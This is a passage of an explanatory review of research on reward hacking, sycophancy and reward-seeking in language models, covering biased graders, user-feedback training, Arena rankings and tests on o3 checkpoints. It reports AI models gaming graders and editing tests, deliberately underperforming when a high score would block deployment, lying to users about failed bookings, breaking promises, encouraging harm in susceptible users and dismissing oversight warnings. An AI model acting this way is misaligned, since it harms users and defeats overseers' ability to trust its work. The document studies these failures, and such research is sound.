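| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark score |
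|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Without a planted bias, training raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health. Every planted bias reduced this gain, and four of the six left the model worse than before training.

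An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Hacking began late for features that mostly accompanied poor answers, such as self-praise, presumably because training on quality was also suppressing them. Features that accompanied good answers spread as quality improved. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that a policy first learns the biases most correlated with quality.

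Hacking did not occur in two runs, blessings in instruction-following and the special structure in health answers. The researchers suspect that the policy almost never produced these features in those runs and so could not discover the bonus. Difficulty also slowed exploitation. When the researchers asked the model to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with three of them but only 66% of the time with the structure, which also spread the most slowly once hacking had begun.

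These runs show more clearly than the others that a grader's bias can cause reward hacking, because the researchers changed only the bias. They don't show how much hacking the smaller biases of real graders cause. The researchers also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the separate scores. It found the start in all six runs, usually within about 20 steps, while a simpler monitor that judged each step on its own missed it in three.

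### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every training step. Yang and colleagues tried to make the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method requires no extra grading.

The idea is that leaving out criteria at random makes a reward that depends on one criterion unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points spread evenly over ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points. But the standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second, so training rewards broad improvement much more consistently. The researchers offer this as an intuition,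 and their experiments don't establish that it explains why the method works.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model (8 billion parameters) peaked at 67.5% on science under Claude's grading, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it fell 16.4 points. Averaged over steps 400–600, dropout raised the score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

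Dropout therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Peak scores were about the same with and without it, so stopping ordinary training at the peak would have produced a better science model than continuing to train with dropout. The method is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is.

The medical gains may be partly luck. Most configurations had only one run, but the researchers ran the medium-sized medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, 3 points above the run with no criteria dropped, and the other scored 23.1%, no improvement. Chance variation of that size is less likely to explain the 7-point gain in science.

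Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because dropping one can leave the other in place. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%. This grouping improved Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain is relative to the weaker of the two medical runs. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

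Claude also graded with rubrics, so these results are about graders that misapply criteria. Dropout can't add a penalty missing from a rubric, and the researchers didn't test whether judges without a rubric preferred the resulting answers.

### AI models as the reference

In all the rubric experiments, one AI grader is judged by the verdicts of other AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of models against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert judgments in each field. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and failures and has a maximum of 100. Human experts agree with one another about as well on such tasks. The strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel did, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The expert data therefore give little reason to side with the panel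 on the 15–28% of new credits where it and the training grader disagreed.

The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds, because a credit counts as false only if all three models reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are correct. In a separate test, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on more than 95% of criteria. But agreement among models, like agreement among human annotators, doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

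The evidence against the weak grader is stronger. It scored only 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts, and its disagreement with the panel grew during training. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference judge could not produce this divergence, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. But a bias that depends on style could. Answers usually grow longer and more formulaic during training, and a judge biased against such answers may grade them more strictly even where they meet the criteria.

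The panel was validated using experts' grades of answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either grader. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues asked physicians to compare a model's answers from before and after training.

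## Evidence from user ratings and deployed assistants

Companies also train on ratings from the people who use their assistants. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta AI users can give one a heart. These ratings are nearly free and come from real conversations, but they differ from a paid annotator's judgment. Users rate an answer at once, usually without checking it, and they often asked because they didn't know the answer. They may also be rating an answer that flatters them.

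Few users rate an assistant's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta AI's users put hearts on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI, and often marked a friendly goodbye. Users also rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right.

Training on user feedback also lets a model learn to treat different users differently, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In contrast, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

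### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and described what had happened in a short April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

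OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to its May post, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they described problems with its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Despite the testers' impressions, the company released the model because users had responded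 well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly measured the kind of approval OpenAI had just trained the model to win. Casper and colleagues had warned about this overlap between training and testing two years earlier. The expert testers' judgments depended less on users' approval, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

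OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In the April post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would bring the signal closer to feedback given after outcomes are known.

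### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had changed and how its tests had come out. It was much less certain about the cause:

| OpenAI's explanation | How OpenAI qualified it |
|---|---|
| Each of the changes contributed to the sycophancy | They "may have", in an "early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
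| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

To find out how much the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without them and compare the two models, but neither post reports doing this. The posts also describe the ratings differently. In April, OpenAI presented them as a normal part of its training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it said the update had added a reward based on them. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but it doesn't explain the difference.

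Some outside summaries dropped OpenAI's qualifications. For example, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs ratings. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a large company's checks and reach the public, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Shapira and colleagues likewise describe the evidence that feedback training amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational.

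### A controlled test at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's posts lack. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would put a heart on a response. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. The researchers randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

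The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one with no weight on hearts, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. If the starting rate was about one heart per thousand messages, the larger increase is only about three extra hearts per ten thousand. But the training affected the answers every user received, including users who gave no hearts. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone.

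In some versions, the hearts counted for too much, and the model repeatedly ended its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is probably a case of causal Goodhart. Users often gave hearts as they said goodbye, so the reward model could learn that goodbyes lead to hearts, although a goodbye doesn't improve the answer before it. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

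Because the researchers assigned users at random and varied only the weight on hearts, the test shows that training on users' reactions changed how the model behaved. It doesn't show that the model became more sycophantic, because they didn't measure whether it endorsed false beliefs. In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that the model gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But in their results, helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the two versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

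### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because they were studying more dangerous behaviour. They started with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), which already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked with the simulated users, another language model gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Their training algorithm learns from separate good and bad examples, which suits this kind of feedback because users seldom compare two answers to the same question.

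| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
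| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking task closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation errors, except that the model can also lie in its messages.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy-like setting susceptible, meaning that they rewarded encouragement while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. Each user had a short background description, which for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The results held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

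An example with invented numbers shows why being rare did not protect these users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouraging a harmful plan earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and training removes it. If the model can tell them apart, encouraging only the susceptible users earns the most reward, however few they are. A smaller share of such users only gives the model fewer chances to learn this.

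### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues found that adding standard safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training, and tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. The filters often helped, but none worked best everywhere. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that it let through.

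Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy model much less harmful to susceptible users. A developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

When the researchers had the model reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would therefore have missed most of these cases.

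The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, but not how many real users would reward such answers. The researchers chose the situations and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They call one setting unrealistic, the one in which users try something harmful and enjoy it. The models are also old. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2, but the largest version they tested had only 27 billion parameters. Meta's test is more recent and involved real users, but an overall rise in hearts doesn't show whether a model treats a small group of users differently.

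### Style and the Chatbot Arena vote

Votes on Chatbot Arena are another form of user feedback, because visitors judge answers to their own prompts. The site ranks models by these votes. Its organisers examined how much style affects the ranking in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024). They added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With answer length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

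$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\, \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much length sways the vote. The fraction is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The full version also includes headings, bold text and lists. Fitting all the votes at once estimates how strong each model would be if the two answers had the same style.

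After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) rose. Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a smaller one.

This doesn't prove that voters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning or covers more of the question, and correcting for style would then also remove some real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate style from quality.

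The correction also covers only the features that someone thought to include. In a 2025 follow-up, Arena observed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and added emojis and tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

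### A Llama 4 variant made for voters

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, in an announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. That version ranked second on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

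The Decoder (2025) reported that the organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which it consistently gave longer, more formatted answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They didn't explain in the statement how Meta adapted the model. Meta may have trained it on votes, given it instructions about style, or done something else.

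Companies can also raise their scores by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

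Singh and colleagues also tested how much companies gain from access to the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may reflect real skill at answering visitors' questions. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

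### Whether sycophancy has fallen

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the broadest recent measurement of sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no clear decline. They tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent each model 60 messages from users who were leaning one way on a decision, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger, and an AI grader counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for it than against it. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points a year in either direction, so a rapid decline is unlikely.

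This is a mild form of sycophancy, because someone's first inclination is often reasonable and giving more arguments for it is not the same as endorsing a false belief. The researchers also had 1,500 people make such decisions with or without a chatbot. The chatbot favoured each person's leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with it than without it, apparently because its answers also contained useful information.

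The results look worse when users ask whether they have behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* also compares 11 models with human advisers. According to Jason Lee's Korean summary, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?", 2026), people approved of the user's actions 39% of the time and the models about 88%, a difference of 49 percentage points. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most commenters had blamed the poster.

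Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because the logs were chosen on the basis of that harm, they can't show how common such conversations are or whether sycophancy caused the harm.

Studies also disagree about whether users want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees", 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed a validating chatbot more than a challenging one, but felt they learned more from the challenging one. Both results could hold if people like validation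 only up to a point. In Hall and Hart's experiment, an ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one, so current assistants may already be close to the level of validation users prefer.

A model can score lower on a sycophancy test without correcting people more. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 2024 models such as GPT-4o-mini agreed with users' opinions less often than models of the GPT-3.5 generation, but gave neutral answers much more often. This may be an improvement on questions of opinion, but a neutral answer to a question of fact would leave a mistaken user uncorrected.

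A model can also change its answers less often because it is more confident. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) therefore measure separately how strongly a model prefers its own answer and how far a user's suggestion shifts that preference. Suppose an old model prefers its answer by 1 unit of log-odds and a suggestion shifts that preference by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. If a newer model prefers its answer by 3 units and the suggestion shifts that by 2, it keeps its answer even though the suggestion influenced it more.

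### Which stage of training is responsible

Training on users' approval is a popular explanation for sycophancy. The economist Daron Acemoglu repeats it in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), an opinion article with no original data. Outsiders can't test this explanation on GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't published copies of the model from each stage of its training. Some developers of open models publish such copies.

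Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

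Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of open models and found that the training stage at which sycophancy appears depends on its type. Even models trained only to predict text were influenced by a claim in the prompt, especially if it came from a professor. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with later training changed its answers more often in response to that objection.

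The two studies seem to conflict. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues objected to models' correct answers, models trained only to predict text abandoned those answers 59–78% of the time, more often than the finished versions did. But the objections in that test escalated to include arguments and citations, and an AI grader judged free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection, which may explain the difference.

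Both studies weaken the claim that preference training creates sycophancy in models that had none, but they don't rule out human ratings as a cause. OpenAI writes in its May post that the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or existing models. If an existing model learned to flatter from users' ratings, a new model fine-tuned on its answers could learn to flatter before training on any ratings itself.

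## Tests of whether models learn to aim at the grader

A model may flatter people out of habit, because training rewarded flattering answers. Or it may have learned to predict what its evaluator will approve of and to act on that prediction. Training rewards both kinds of model equally, but they can behave differently when the evaluator changes, makes a mistake the model can predict, or is absent.

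### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that loses the diamond but tampers with the camera can win the same approval as one that keeps the diamond safe.

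As with the robot hand, the evaluators see only part of what happened. But the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so the system already contains the information the evaluators lack. ARC asks how to get it out.

An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in hard ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

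- The direct translator finds where the predictor's calculations place the diamond and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

The translator's answers follow the truth, and the simulator's follow human judgment. In the easy cases these agree, so both reporters match every label and training favours neither. Any mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect translator only 9,900. Correcting the 100 labels only makes their scores equal again. Adding cases in which the camera fools the labellers gives the simulator an advantage, because the labellers will say the diamond is there when it is gone, and training will count the true answer as an error.

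Developers could select reporters for some property other than agreement with labels. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for ideas, and one idea was to reward answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state, which the simulator largely ignores. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers vary more without becoming more truthful.

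ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejected any method that had a coherent counterexample, however unlikely. The thought experiment therefore shows that human labels can't separate the two reporters, but it doesn't show which one training would produce.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a similar question experimentally in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use. "Belief" here means information that the model has learned and that affects what it does.

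Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which is scoring well through behaviour the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a note by the study's senior author, gives an example of each combination:

| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A model hardcodes the answers to a program's tests because it expects this to score higher | A boat in a racing game spins in circles and collects points, with no concept of a reward |
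| No reward hacking | A model considers hardcoding the answers, but expects a grader to catch it and solves the task properly | A model solves the task without considering the grader |

The two models in the bottom row produce the same work. If developers use them where nobody checks for hardcoded answers, the first may start hardcoding them, while the second has no reason to. Safety tests may not distinguish the two, since a reward-seeking model that recognises a test can give the answer it expects the testers to want. If it does misbehave and developers train against the behaviour, it may learn only that this grader penalises it.

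### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To test whether models aim at the grader, Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, then swapped them. Stating the preferences in the prompt worked badly because models recognised the test. GPT-5.5, for example, identified the contrast between grader and user and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

The researchers instead finetuned each model on about 9,200 invented documents, including company memos, news articles and academic papers. Half described what an automated OpenAI grader rewards, and half described what the other authority prefers. None showed an AI model acting on these preferences, because the finetuned model might then have simply copied that behavior.

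The first preferences concerned trivial matters of coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. If $R_1$ is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions, and $R_2$ the share of the second's, the measure is

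$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it ignores both. The researchers used log-odds because a style that a model almost always or almost never uses has little room to change in percentage points.

An earlier version of the test failed because it used documents about only one authority. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that has learned to please users might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users share the grader's preferences. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences rules this out.

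To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved this version towards users, but not far enough. That is plausible, but it means a change in the gap is better evidence than the gap's size.

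### Broken promises at two stages of training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

One test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model needs a file-editing tool to complete a programming job, but to get the necessary access rights it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the opposite. With about 300 attempts behind each figure, the models broke their promise at these rates:

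| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before the finetuning, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It followed the grader towards honesty as well as away from it, since documents about a grader who rewards honesty almost stopped it from breaking promises, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

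In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader would run tests on the code, which an unfinished task would fail. It made the promise and broke it, and its reasoning described this as "explicit deception". The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. On a second honesty test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

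For coding style, the researchers made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 programming tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law) grew during training. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

The trend varied from test to test. It was clear on the short Python tasks and on the test with the promise. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, with an estimated 17% probability that it had grown. On a test where models work through programming exercises as agents, the probability that the gap had grown was between 60% and 81%, depending on which authority the grader was compared with. Ten further tests allowed 30 comparisons with the grader, and in 20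 of them the probability that the gap had grown was above 95%.

### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might simply have used the documents more. All the checkpoints were about equally good at answering direct questions about the documents, but the late one mentioned them more often while it worked. When Højmark and colleagues counted only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew. However, on each of the ten further tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts met this condition, and on several tests none did.

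Another possibility is that some of the documents became more believable than others. After long training on graded code, a model might find it plausible that a grader cares about quotation marks and absurd that OpenAI's executives do. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism, and the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every authority. They consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated ratings may not reflect how much the documents influence it. The honesty results are harder to explain this way. A coding grader that rewards admitting failure is presumably less familiar to such a model than one that rewards finished work, yet the late checkpoint also acted on documents describing the former.

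The researchers also haven't tested whether the late checkpoint would favour the grader over another authority on code, such as Python's official style guide. They finetuned only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times, on a smaller model with an earlier version of the method, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. Chance variation between copies is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 78 points.

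The results may not apply to other kinds of training. They come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and every grader in the documents was an automated program. A model trained on people's ratings might track human approval in a similar way, but the study doesn't test this. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as context-specific. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats.

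### Models that had learned to cheat

The method also gave a larger gap for models with a record of cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original versions the same documents about coding style. Averaged over the three other authorities, the shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was:

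| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops, so they probably learned something broader about satisfying graders. These figures cover one feature on the short Python tasks, where the other two features showed the same trend. Kimi's increase was much smaller, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly. But Kimi is also a Chinese model, so an OpenAI grader may influence it less.

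Reward-seeking can also grow without much visible cheating, so a developer who only counts exploits could miss it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for "metagaming" in the same o3 training run. Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given. It became more common during the run, both in safety tests and in difficult engineering tasks, while successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very rare.

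Metagaming doesn't always mean reward-seeking, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. A model's reasoning is also open to interpretation. A forum post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, disputes whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The document method depends less on interpretation because it compares what two copies of a model do.

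### What happened after safety training

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before its release, so the late checkpoint is not the model that people used. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the effect on metagaming differed greatly between tests:

- On an impossible programming task, it barely fell, from 62.1% of attempts to 58.3%.
- On a test about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
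- On a test in which a high score would stop the model from being deployed, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Misaligned actions, meaning deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The improvement on the second test could mean that the model had become honest for good reasons, or that it no longer wrote down its thoughts about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which, though methods that read a model's internal activity might help. Reasoning about being graded seems to be rare in ordinary use, since they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

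*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test with the same ambiguity. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, but includes a hint that the other kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt included a warning that people would review its reasoning, and in one case it dismissed the warning as a bluff.

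Commenters on the post disagreed about why the released model followed the hint less. One argued that OpenAI's training had mostly worked for the right reasons. Another replied that o3 wrote at length about being tested when it ignored the hint, so part of the improvement came from the model recognising a trap.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why safety training might leave such a split. The paper considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose that a completed mission is worth 1, that breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, and that the monitor catches 10% of violations and subtracts 2 for each. Breaking the rule then raises the average reward from missions by 0.4 and the average penalty by 0.2, so training favours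 it. If the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor, the average penalty falls. Separate safety training may not change this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow rules only in the safety exercises. The paper analyses incentives and doesn't measure how often real models make that distinction.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

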